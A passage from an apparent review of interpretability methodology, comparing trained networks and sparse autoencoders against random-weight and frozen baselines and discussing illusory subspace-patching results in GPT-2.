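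They then gave each word as many random features as it had real ones, and the embeddings predicted these random features with a score of 0.10. Predicting the random features from their own table gave a maximum of only 0.13, so the embeddings predicted meaningless features nearly as well as possible. For the real features, the score was 0.25 out of a possible 0.27. In a larger collection, the scores were 0.06 out of 0.11 for random features and 0.18 out of 0.22 for real ones.

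Herasimchyk and colleagues conclude that successful prediction does not show that embeddings contain the features. They are right that the score alone does not show this, but the real features still scored two and a half to three times as high as the random ones. The random features' score of 0.10 may not depend on the embeddings at all. If every feature had been equally likely to go to every word, ten guesses per word would have scored below 0.01. Some features probably stayed more common than others, so a method could score higher by guessing the common ones for every word. The table of random numbers removed this shortcut along with the meaning, which made the baseline too easy to beat.

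### Random weights, frozen parts and noise

Randomising a network's weights tests whether a finding depends on anything the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) made this test well known. A saliency map highlights the pixels that are meant to explain an image classifier's decision. Adebayo and colleagues took a trained classifier, replaced its weights with random ones layer by layer, starting from the output, and recomputed the maps at each stage.

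Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed, even though the network could no longer classify anything. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. Plain gradient maps and ordinary GradCAM maps did change. For some other methods, the outline of a bird was still visible after several stages of randomisation, but the maps no longer matched the originals in which pixels counted for or against the decision.

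"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also tested networks trained on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than guessing on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes the weight test depends on the images. It used pictures with more than one object, only one of which determined the correct answer. Guided Backpropagation passed on these pictures. Its maps picked out the relevant object for a trained network and looked different for one with random weights. A picture of a single object may be a poor test because a map of its edges looks sensible whether or not the network has learned anything. A random-weight baseline is most informative on data where trained and untrained networks should give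 different results.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* compares three ways to randomise a language model. The first replaces every weight matrix, including the embeddings, with random numbers that have the same mean and variance as the original. The second does the same but keeps the trained embeddings, which already place related words near each other, so this baseline tests what the later layers add. The third uses the model as it was before training began. Its weights can be much smaller or larger than the trained ones, so a difference in results may come from their scale.

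Researchers can also randomise only part of the network. Randomising the weights of one block tests whether that block matters to the result, and a checkpoint saved partway through training helps show when the result appeared. To test a sparse autoencoder rather than the network, researchers can freeze its decoder directions at random values and train only the encoder, or freeze a random encoder and train only the decoder. Shi and colleagues note that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common measures.

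One baseline keeps the trained weights and replaces the inputs with noise. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* describes a control that gives each token a new random vector every time it occurs, so "judge" has a different vector in every sentence. No label written from the text can then predict the activations, so scores should fall to chance. If they do not, the scoring is flawed. For example, the grader may be able to guess the answers from the layout of the test.

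### Interpretability as statistical inference

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes making such comparisons routine. It argues that an explanation of a network is an estimate, inferred from a limited number of runs, and should meet the same standards as other estimates. Researchers should state what they are estimating and how uncertain the estimate is, and test it against a null hypothesis, which here means an explicit alternative account of how the same result could arise.

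The researcher chooses a measure of how well the explanation fits, such as a probe's accuracy, and applies the entire method to the real network and to many randomised networks. She then checks where the real result falls among the random ones.

*Dead Salmons* applies this to BERT, with 100 randomised copies. Probes for whether a film review was positive or negative did much better than guessing at every layer. But the test could not distinguish them from probes on the randomised copies at any layer, although the trained model's advantage grew in the later layers. Probes on the randomised copies probably work because a random network still gives different words different vectors, and words such as "awful" are strong clues to a review's sentiment. For parts of speech, the test could distinguish only BERT's middle layers from the random networks.

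*Dead Salmons* argues that many of the fixes so far, such as limiting a probe's capacity or adding a random baseline, are themselves statistical remedies that researchers have introduced one case at a time. It makes this argument in reply to the objection that these failures belong to particular methods and that better methods will fix them. Rotating the activations at random or shuffling labels also takes little extra compute, because the network needs no retraining and researchers can reuse stored activations. *Dead Salmons* exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to produce hypotheses. That seems right, provided that nobody later presents the hypotheses as findings.

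### When a random network also scores well

A random network still turns each text into activations by a fixed rule. Adebayo and colleagues mention evidence that untrained networks can be useful, for example for removing noise from an image. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* raises the possibility that a sparse autoencoder trained on a random network faithfully describes that network's simple computation. If so, a good score on a random network need not be a false positive.

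The objection is correct about some claims. If a latent in a random network fires on the word "judge" and nothing else, the label "the word 'judge'" is true. A researcher who only wants to predict when a latent fires doesn't need the network to have learned anything. But if she claims that training gave the network a concept of judges, her latent doesn't support that claim when a random network has an equally good one. More generally, Biderman and colleagues treat it as an open problem whether a pattern in the activations comes from the input data, the model's processing, or the minds of the researchers who interpret it.

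For claims about learning, the useful measure is how much better the trained network does than the random one. *Dead Salmons* illustrates this with probes that predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160M, a small language model. The trained embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. After these embeddings passed through layers with random weights, the figure was about 38%. With the trained layers, it was clearly higher, so those layers did more than pass on geography already in the embeddings. A comparison with guessing would have attributed all of the explained variation to the trained layers, including the part already available from the embeddings.

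Subtracting the baseline's score from the trained model's can still miss a real difference. Hewitt and Liang put ELMo's word vectors through an untrained network and trained a linear probe for parts of speech on the result. It reached 96.3%, against 96.6% for ELMo's second layer. This small gap probably understates what the layer had learned about grammar. On the control task with random tags, the probe got about 76% on the untrained network and 65% on ELMo, so words were harder to identify from ELMo's activations. To do equally well on parts of speech, the probe on ELMo must have relied more on something else, probably information about grammar that ELMo had drawn from the rest of the sentence.

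## Trained and random sparse autoencoders compared

Researchers can randomise either the sparse autoencoder or the language model it is fitted to. Some have frozen parts of the autoencoder at random values while keeping a trained model. Others have fitted ordinary autoencoders to models with random weights. The random versions come close to the trained ones on several standard scores but fall far behind on others.

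### A test with known features

A language model's true features are unknown, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) began *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* with artificial activations whose features they chose themselves. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained autoencoders that already had the correct size and sparsity, with 3,200 latents and about 20 active at a time.

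They measured reconstruction by explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − (average squared reconstruction error) / (total variance of the activations).

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average activation scores 0. Recovery of each true feature is measured by its highest cosine similarity with any latent's decoder direction. For comparison, the closest of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions would have a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with a given true feature.

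In the first version of the test, every feature was equally common. Three popular designs, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with cosine similarity above 0.8. A fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features, so the activations contained enough information to find them. TopK allows the same number of active latents on every input, while BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the stricter rule allows fewer alternative solutions.

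In the second version, some features appeared in about one activation in 16 and others in one in 300,000. This spread is closer to the long tail of rare latents in real autoencoders. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

The 7% to 9% recovery rate makes the second result look worse than it is. The frequencies were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale covering 4.3 powers of ten, so the most common 8% of features cover 0.08 × 4.3 = 0.344 of a power of ten and account for about 1 − 10^(−0.344), or 55%, of all feature occurrences. By the same calculation, which is not in the paper, the most common 43% account for almost 99%. These shares are upper limits for the recovered features, since no autoencoder recovered exactly the most common ones. But an autoencoder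 that misses nine features in ten may still have recovered features that account for half of all occurrences.

The first version is more damaging because no feature was rare, and three designs reconstructed two thirds of the variance even though almost all of their directions were wrong.

Korznikov and colleagues made the features independent, which real features are not. They repeated the comparison on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated features, and TopK again did best. With 20 active latents, its average cosine similarity with the nearest true feature was 0.64, against 0.31 to 0.44 for the other designs. The four designs ranked in the same order by explained variance as by recovery. Explained variance may therefore be useful for choosing between autoencoders, even though a high value does not show that an autoencoder found the right features.

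### Freezing parts of an autoencoder

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues used two layers of Google's Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Meta's Llama-3-8B. They trained ordinary autoencoders and three restricted versions on 500 million tokens of web text. One version had a frozen random decoder, and another had a random encoder that was frozen except for its firing thresholds. In the third, the soft-frozen decoder, the directions started at random and could move, but each had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

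They compared the autoencoders on four measures, including explained variance, label scores and probing. For label scores, GPT-4o-mini labelled 200 latents per autoencoder, and a second copy of the model used each label to separate 50 passages on which the latent fired from 50 on which it didn't. For probing, they found the five latents that best separated examples of a concept, such as positive reviews, from other examples, and trained a classifier on the best one alone or on all five.

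The last measure, causal editing, tests whether changing some latents changes one fact and leaves others alone. For example, the researchers learned which latents to copy, then copied those latents' values from "Tokyo" into a run on "Paris". A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

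The table gives the results for BatchTopK with 160 active latents, averaged over three training runs.

| Model and autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 12: fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
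| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |
| Llama, layer 16: fully trained | 0.805 | 0.766 | 0.874 | 0.533 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.699 | 0.752 | 0.848 | 0.519 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.426 | 0.689 | 0.771 | 0.491 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.424 | 0.713 | 0.798 | 0.492 |

Label scores on Gemma were also close, averaging 0.88 for the soft-frozen version and 0.90 for the fully trained one. Latents in the restricted autoencoders received labels as specific as "terms related to measurements and quantities". The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

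No single baseline matched the fully trained autoencoders on all three measures, although the paper's abstract says that the baselines "match" them. The abstract gives baseline scores of 0.87 against 0.90 for labels, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing, but these scores come from different baselines. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing but only 0.55 on causal editing, and the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on causal editing but only 0.66 on probing.

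The scores also look closer than they are because neither test has a baseline of zero. Guessing gets 0.5 in the probing test. In causal editing, an edit that changed nothing would get about 0.5, since it would always fail to move Paris to Japan but would leave the other facts intact. On Gemma's layer 12, the frozen decoder's margin above 0.5 was 87% of the trained autoencoder's in single-latent probing, but only 25% in causal editing.

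The causal editing results on Llama are also hard to interpret, because the trained autoencoder scored 0.533, barely better than doing nothing. The same is true of the trained autoencoder on Gemma's layer 19, which scored 0.512. The baselines scored about the same as the trained autoencoders, but this may only mean that every autoencoder failed.

### How much a soft-frozen decoder can learn

The soft-frozen decoder accounts for most of the close matches, so it matters how random it is. Korznikov and colleagues argue that it can learn almost no meaningful directions. They calculate that an arbitrary feature has less than a 10⁻³¹⁵ chance of having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any of Gemma's 73,728 starting directions.

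That calculation is about matching a feature exactly, and a latent can be useful without doing so. Suppose a latent starts at the random direction *r*, and the model has a feature *u* at right angles to it. Training can move the latent to

*d* = 0.8*r* + 0.6*u*.

This is a unit vector, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Its cosine with *r* is 0.8, so it satisfies the restriction, and its cosine with *u* is 0.6. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of 1/√2304, or about 0.02, with any given feature. The soft-frozen latent's cosine with the feature can therefore be about 29 times the typical random value. The latent that starts closest to the feature, at a cosine of about 0.09, can reach 0.67 with training.

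This calculation is not in the paper, and it shows what the restriction allows rather than what happened in training. But Korznikov and colleagues also report scores for tighter restrictions, which help to show how much the movement matters. The table below gives these scores for BatchTopK on Gemma's layer 12, with the second column calculated as above. The directions of the fully frozen decoder were drawn in the same way here as those of the soft-frozen ones, so its scores differ slightly from those in the previous table.

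| Lowest cosine allowed with the start | Highest possible cosine with a new orthogonal feature | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fully frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| No limit (fully trained) | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

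At a cosine similarity limit of 0.95, each direction can turn by only 18 degrees. Yet this closes 62% of the gap between the fully frozen and fully trained decoders in explained variance, and 75% in causal editing. Small learned changes to the directions evidently account for much of the improvement. Korznikov and colleagues emphasise how little the probing and editing scores fall between 0.80 and 0.95, but training could still adjust the directions in all three soft-frozen versions. The fully frozen decoder is the better random baseline for a claim about directions, and it did clearly worse on causal editing.

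Even when the decoder is fully frozen, the encoder can still learn when each latent fires, which is what label and probing scores measure. Claims about when latents fire therefore need the frozen encoder as a baseline. On Gemma's layer 12, the frozen encoder scored 0.638 in single-latent probing, while the trained autoencoder scored 0.721.

Korznikov and colleagues chose the limit of 0.8 because they had noticed that ordinary decoders also move slowly. After a tenth of its training, one JumpReLU autoencoder had an explained variance of 0.82, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most of its decoder directions still had a cosine of around 0.8 or more with their starting positions. They offer the unconfirmed hypothesis that an autoencoder may get most of its accuracy by learning to select from many nearly random directions. The slow movement is also compatible with feature learning, since a direction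 at a cosine of 0.8 from its start may already have moved a long way towards a feature.

The criticism of the probing test holds up better. With JumpReLU on Gemma's layer 12, the best single latent scored 0.702 with a fully frozen decoder and 0.704 with a trained one. An autoencoder with 73,728 latents gives the researcher many chances to find one that happens to correlate with a concept, so a good single-latent score is poor evidence that the autoencoder isolated the concept. The support for this criticism is weaker on layer 19, where the frozen decoder scored 0.727 and the trained one 0.813.

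Across all the models and designs Korznikov and colleagues tested, the trained autoencoder did significantly better than the frozen versions in 30 of 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for single-latent probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. These results are hard to reconcile with the word "match", but many of the differences are small, which supports the paper's main recommendation to report the baselines alongside the usual scores. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They think a design that clearly beat the frozen versions would provide stronger evidence of real feature learning.

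### Ordinary autoencoders on random language models

Freezing part of an autoencoder leaves the language model's learned structure in place. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Thomas Heap and colleagues instead fitted ordinary autoencoders to randomised models. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, comparing each trained model with its three randomised versions (all weights random, all but the embeddings random, and untrained) and with the noise control, in which words have no fixed vectors.

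They labelled 100 latents from each autoencoder, scored the labels by fuzzing (the test with marked tokens), and summarised the results as an AUROC. In the largest model, the curves for the trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the randomised networks scored lower than the trained one. The problem was therefore worst in the largest models, which most resemble the ones people want to interpret.

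The autoencoders' large size might make high label scores easier to get, but it can't fully explain them. Heap and colleagues gave each autoencoder 64 latents per dimension, or about 33,000 latents for the smallest model and 262,000 for the largest. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so only the larger autoencoders could give every token its own latent. On the one-billion-parameter model, autoencoders with only two latents per dimension and four active at a time reconstructed the activations much worse, but their label scores hardly changed.

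Label scores don't measure how complicated the labelled pattern is. A latent that fires on the word "vegetables" and a latent that fires on references to a broken promise could both score 0.95. To measure the difference, Heap and colleagues summed each latent's activation for each distinct token in its top examples and calculated the entropy of the resulting distribution. The entropy is zero if all the activation falls on one token, and rises as the activation spreads over more tokens.

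The paper's appendix gives both scores for two randomly chosen latents from each autoencoder on the largest model. The table averages these scores. Each average covers only eight latents, so it is a rough guide.

| Network | Label score, layers 0–12 | Entropy, layers 0–12 | Label score, layers 16–28 | Entropy, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.14 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| Random weights, trained embeddings | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.07 |
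| All weights random | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| Noise control | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.52 |

In the later layers of this small sample, latents from the random networks were easier to describe than those from the trained network, and their labels scored higher. One latent in a fully random network fired only on the word "vegetables", giving it an entropy of zero, and its label scored 0.96. Latents at the same depth in the trained network responded to patterns that involve many different tokens, such as parts of surnames.

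The entropy therefore separates the trained network from the random ones, as it did in the full results, where it rose with depth only in the trained network. It can't separate the trained network from the noise control, whose latents also fire on many different tokens. Researchers need to look at both entropy and label quality, because Heap and colleagues found latents with high entropy and good labels only in the trained network. They regard the entropy as a first attempt at measuring abstractness, but it can't distinguish a latent that fires on twenty unrelated tokens from one that fires on twenty words for the same idea.

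Some of the published labels also raise doubts about fuzzing. A latent in layer 16 of a fully random network has the label "polite expressions of gratitude" and a score of 0.946. In all five of its printed examples, it fires on the letters "cou", in words such as "couple" and the French "découvrir". The appendix may have paired the label with the wrong latent. Alternatively, if the grader receives several passages together, it could detect that the same letters are repeatedly marked and accept those passages regardless of the label. The noise control would not reveal this shortcut, because its latents do not fire on a recurring token.

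The same version of Llama 3.1 wrote the labels and graded them, so the grading was not independent. The comparison with random networks is still informative because all the networks went through the same procedure.

### Why random networks produce readable latents

Any one passage of text contains only a few of the words and subjects that language can express. If *z* is a long list recording which properties are present, most of its entries are zero. Suppose the model's input is *x* = *Dz*, where each column of *D* is the direction for one property. A layer that multiplies its input by a random matrix *W* then produces

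*Wx* = *W*(*Dz*) = (*WD*)*z*.

Multiplying by *W* changes the directions from the columns of *D* to the columns of *WD*, but leaves the sparse list *z* unchanged. If "vegetables" always enters the layer as one fixed vector, it always leaves as another fixed vector. An autoencoder can have a latent for that output vector even if the network has learned nothing about vegetables.

Real layers also contain nonlinear steps. Heap and colleagues tested these by passing artificial sparse data through a small random network, and found that autoencoders could still reconstruct the output from a few active latents. When the input was normally distributed noise, the network's output was easier to reconstruct sparsely than the noise itself. Random networks may therefore create some sparse structure as well as preserve what is in the text. Heap and colleagues do not claim to know which effect matters more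 in language models.

In the noise control, words have no fixed vectors, and label scores drop to chance even though the layers are trained. This fits the second explanation, that random networks preserve structure from the text.

Heap and colleagues' artificial data had 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at once, and their autoencoders recovered the features almost perfectly when the sparsity penalty was well chosen. The failures in Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic test occurred with 32 features per dimension rather than two, and with four times as many active at once. Whether an autoencoder finds the true feature directions depends heavily on how crowded they are, which nobody knows for large language models.

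### Tests that random networks fail

Bricken and colleagues found that label scores clearly separated a trained one-layer language model from a random one. Heap and colleagues consider this consistent with their own results, in which the gap between trained and random models was wider for small models.

Tests on board-game models give a much sharper separation. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used two small models trained to predict moves, one on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million random games of Othello. The models saw only lists of moves, but the moves determine the position of every piece. Karvonen and colleagues could therefore check latents against facts such as "there is a knight on f3" without anyone having to write or judge a label.

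They used two measures. For coverage, they found the latent that best predicted each of these facts and averaged the F1 scores. For board reconstruction, they used 1,000 games to find latents that were at least 95% precise for some fact, then tried to rebuild the boards in 1,000 other games from those latents alone. The table gives the best result for each method, including linear probes trained directly on the facts.

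| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder on random model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder on trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe on trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The trained model's latents could rebuild most of a chess board, while the random model's could rebuild almost none. Each coverage score uses the best of thousands of latents, so some of it comes from luck, but the random model had the same advantage and still scored only 0.11 on chess. It scored higher on Othello, at 0.27, probably because facts about an Othello board are more common. A given square holds a black disc far more often than a white knight, so the disc is easier to predict by accident.

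Karvonen and colleagues conclude that the autoencoders' performance comes from structure the models learned. But the autoencoders missed much of that structure. The probes recovered nearly all the information about the board from the activations, while for a typical chess fact the best single latent had an F1 score of only about 0.5.

Heap and colleagues attribute the difference between the chess results and their own to the data. In language, a meaningful concept usually appears rarely, so the sparse patterns in the text tend to match things people can name, whereas a useful chess concept may be present in most positions. The difference in what the tests require may matter more. Describing a latent that fires on "vegetables" requires only the current word, which a random network passes along. Determining whether there is a knight on f3 requires tracking every earlier move that could have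 put it there or removed it, which a random network has not learned to do.

Korznikov and colleagues' probing results separate trained autoencoders from restricted ones less clearly. When probes used five latents instead of one, trained autoencoders beat the best restricted version in every comparison, by 3% to 8%. On Gemma's layer 12, the four extra latents raised the trained autoencoder's score by 0.128 and the soft-frozen one's by 0.064. This suggests that trained latents complement one another better, but Korznikov and colleagues consider the gaps too small to show that groups of latents capture concepts that single latents miss.

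*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) tested control over a known circuit in GPT-2 Small. The circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", and earlier work had identified the components that lead the model to answer "Mary". Makelov and colleagues tried to change what those components represent, such as which name came first, by editing only a few latents.

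Each edit uses two sentences that differ only in the property to be changed. Call their activations *a* and *a*′. The edit removes some of the latents active in the first sentence and adds some of those active in the second, choosing them to bring *a* as close as possible to *a*′. The number of latents changed can't exceed a fixed limit, such as two, four or six, because with enough changes even random directions could rebuild *a*′. The edit succeeds if the model then gives the same answer as when *a*′ replaces *a* completely. The method doesn't use labels, so a latent can help even if nobody can describe it.

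Makelov and colleagues built a reference dictionary by hand, averaging the activations for each name and each word order. Replacing one of its directions with another gave the right answer more than 80% of the time. Autoencoders trained on sentences of this type could be used to change the word order and, to a small extent, the recipient's name, but this took more edits. Autoencoders trained on the same sentences with frozen random decoders did much worse, so the sparse control test does detect something that training adds to the directions.

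Autoencoders trained on ordinary web text, the kind most researchers use, did no better than the frozen ones. A noticeable effect often required changing 32 or more latents. The comparison is not quite fair to the web-text autoencoders, because they had to cover all kinds of text with the same number of active latents or fewer, while the frozen ones were trained on exactly the sentences in the test. A frozen decoder trained on web text would have been a better baseline, but Makelov and colleagues did not include one. They also did not tune the autoencoders exhaustively. Many of the web-text latents did match names and positions in these sentences, so the result still suggests that an autoencoder can have latents with good labels for a task and yet give little control over it.

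Heap and colleagues reach much the same conclusion from their experiments as Korznikov and colleagues. They claim only that average label scores do not show that autoencoders find more in trained models than in random ones, not that autoencoders find nothing more. The chess results support this reading, because autoencoders could not have rebuilt the boards if they could find only what random networks also contain.

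### Features of the activations and features of the model

Some interpretability researchers argue that the problem lies in how sparse autoencoders are trained, as well as in the choice of score. The training does not take into account how later layers use the activations that the autoencoder reconstructs. The autoencoder may therefore find patterns that help describe the activations (features of the activations) rather than the quantities that the model uses in its computation (features of the model).

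An autoencoder's latents can differ from the variables a model uses, even when the model is fully trained. Suppose a model handles formal and informal text in English and French, and its later layers use the language and the tone separately. The model then uses two variables, each with two possible values. An autoencoder could represent every text with two active latents, such as "French" and "formal". It could also have four latents, "formal French", "informal French", "formal English" and "informal English", with only one active on each text. Training favours the second solution because it is sparser.

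All four labels would be correct and would predict the latents' activations on unseen passages, and the latents would easily outperform random directions. A researcher might still conclude that the model has a dedicated mechanism for formal French, when it processes the language and the tone independently.

Activations can also contain patterns that the model does not use. For example, if legal texts in the data tend to have long sentences, the activations may reflect this correlation even if no later layer uses it. Random networks are the extreme case, because their activations contain a lot of structure from the text but they have not learned to use any of it.

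A description in different units from those the model uses still seems useful for finding out what information is present. Someone who knows that the model distinguishes formal French from the other three combinations of language and tone has learned something true about it, and can work out from the later layers that language and tone act separately. Such a description seems less useful for predicting what the model will do in a new situation, such as formal text in a third language, because the prediction depends on which variables the model uses.

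Another reply is that researchers can intervene on a latent and see whether the output changes. This rules out patterns the model ignores completely. It is less effective against the four combined latents, because adding "formal French" would change both the language and the tone of the output, as its label predicts. The researcher would have to test whether the two effects can be separated, and nothing in the autoencoder would suggest running that test.

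Shi and colleagues describe two kinds of method that use more information about the model's computation than sparse autoencoders do. Transcoders learn to reproduce what part of a layer does to its input, rather than to rebuild a single set of activations, and other methods split the trained weights into components. A transcoder has to match the computation more closely than an autoencoder does, but its features can still reflect patterns in the data. For example, if a layer only rotates its input, a transcoder can represent the rotation using whatever sparse patterns the text contains, including ones the model never uses. Korznikov and colleagues suggest applying the same frozen baselines to transcoders but have not yet done so.

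## Checking interventions against controls

Even if a label perfectly predicts when a latent fires, the network may not use that latent. Intervening on the latent seems to settle whether it does. The text stays the same, so a property that merely correlates with the label, such as sentence length, can't explain a change in the output.

But the output can also change through a path that the network does not normally use.

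### Patching and steering step by step

Where activation patching copies a component's whole activation from one run into another, subspace patching copies only the part along one direction or a few. The researcher picks two inputs that differ in a single property, runs the network on both, and records the activations *a* (the run she will change) and *a*′ (the run she copies from). For a unit vector *v*, she then reruns the first input with

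patched activation = *a* + (*a*′ · *v* − *a* · *v*)*v*.

The bracketed term is the difference between the two runs' scores on *v*. The patch gives the activation the second run's score on *v* and leaves everything orthogonal to *v* unchanged.

Steering needs no second run. The researcher adds *mv* to the activation, usually at every token. A negative strength *m* pushes the activation in the opposite direction.

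Both methods can put the network into a state that no text would produce, and this is where they can mislead.

### A patch that works through an unused path

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example with three neurons. The network receives a number *x* and computes the activation (*x*, 0, *x*). Its output is

0 × (first neuron) + 2 × (second neuron) + 1 × (third neuron) = *x*.

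So the network copies its input, and the third neuron does the work. The first neuron carries the input too, but its output weight is zero. The second neuron has a strong connection to the output but is always zero. (The published example gives it a weight of −2, which only flips a sign in what follows.)

When the network runs on input 1 with values patched in from a run on input 5, the output should change from 1 to 5 if the patch transfers the input.

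| Patch | Activation afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First neuron | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second neuron | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second neurons together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch succeeds without changing the third neuron. The two runs score 5/√2 and 1/√2 on the direction, so the patch adds (4/√2) × (1, 1, 0)/√2 = (2, 2, 0). The difference in scores comes from the first neuron, but the direction weights the first two neurons equally, so the patch adds half of the first neuron's difference to the second neuron. The second neuron then has a value it never takes in normal use, and it changes the output through its weight of 2.

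Makelov and colleagues call the first neuron's direction disconnected and the second's dormant. A direction that mixes the two varies with the input because of its disconnected part and can move the output because of its dormant part, so it has both properties that a successful patch needs. The effect is largest when the two are mixed equally, as they are here.

### The same effect in GPT-2

In the conference version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) looked for such directions in GPT-2 Small, using the sentences in which John gives something to Mary. Earlier work had found attention heads (parts that move information between tokens) in layers 7 and 8 that signal whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to copy the other name.

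The MLP of layer 8, a block of neurons that processes each token separately, is between the two groups. It contributes almost nothing to the task because the signal passes around it in the residual stream. In the three-neuron example, the first two neurons represent this MLP and the third represents the path around it.

Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find the direction that, when patched, best makes the model answer as if the names were in the other order. They ran it once in the MLP and once in the residual stream, then tested both directions on new names and a new sentence template. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, and how often it reversed that preference. A reduction of 100% would mean the model had no preference between the two names on average.

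| Patch | Reduction in preference | Preference reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Patching one direction in the MLP removed nearly half of the model's preference, but patching the entire MLP made the model slightly more confident. Most of the direction's effect also depended on a component that cannot affect the output. The MLP has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space have no effect on anything later.

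The most informative control used an MLP with random weights. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on the random MLP's activations, patched along it, and added the resulting change in the random MLP's output to the real MLP's output. This reduced the model's preference even more than the original direction had. The search can therefore succeed in an MLP that has learned nothing, as long as it is in the right place, so success in the trained MLP is not evidence about what that MLP learned.

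They found a stronger version of the pattern with facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. For 40 pairs of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, they searched MLP layers for a direction that would swap the answer when patched, and they often found one. Removing the disconnected part of the direction eliminated the effect, and patching the whole MLP did almost nothing.

This also matters for model editing, in which researchers change a fact in a model by altering a layer's weights. Makelov and colleagues prove that every such patch has an equivalent small weight edit, and in their tests the edit worked about as well as the patch. An edit can therefore succeed in a layer that does not store the fact, which other researchers had observed but not explained.

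### What the reply disputes

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. The group includes developers of distributed alignment search, one of whom, Atticus Geiger, also co-authored the conference version of the Makelov et al. paper.

Their best argument is that the check Makelov and colleagues use rejects a direction that everyone agrees is correct. The check is to remove a direction's disconnected part and see whether the effect survives. In the three-neuron network, the correct direction is the third neuron's, (0, 0, 1). The output responds only to changes along (0, 2, 1), so the connected part of the third neuron's direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, only 20% of the full effect.

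The same calculation for the illusory direction gives 2.6, or 40% of the effect, so the correct direction does worse on the check than the illusory one. But these figures depend on the length of the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2), which Wu and colleagues leave at 0.45 when they patch. They note that Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it to length 1, and expect this to make the problem worse. However, repeating the calculation with rescaling gives an output of 5 for both directions.

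Either way, the check cannot distinguish the two directions in this network, and this supports a weaker form of the objection. The example may be an unfair test of the check, because the network's output is a single number and any connected part, once rescaled, transfers all of it. In GPT-2, the MLP's output has 768 dimensions, so a connected part can easily point the wrong way.

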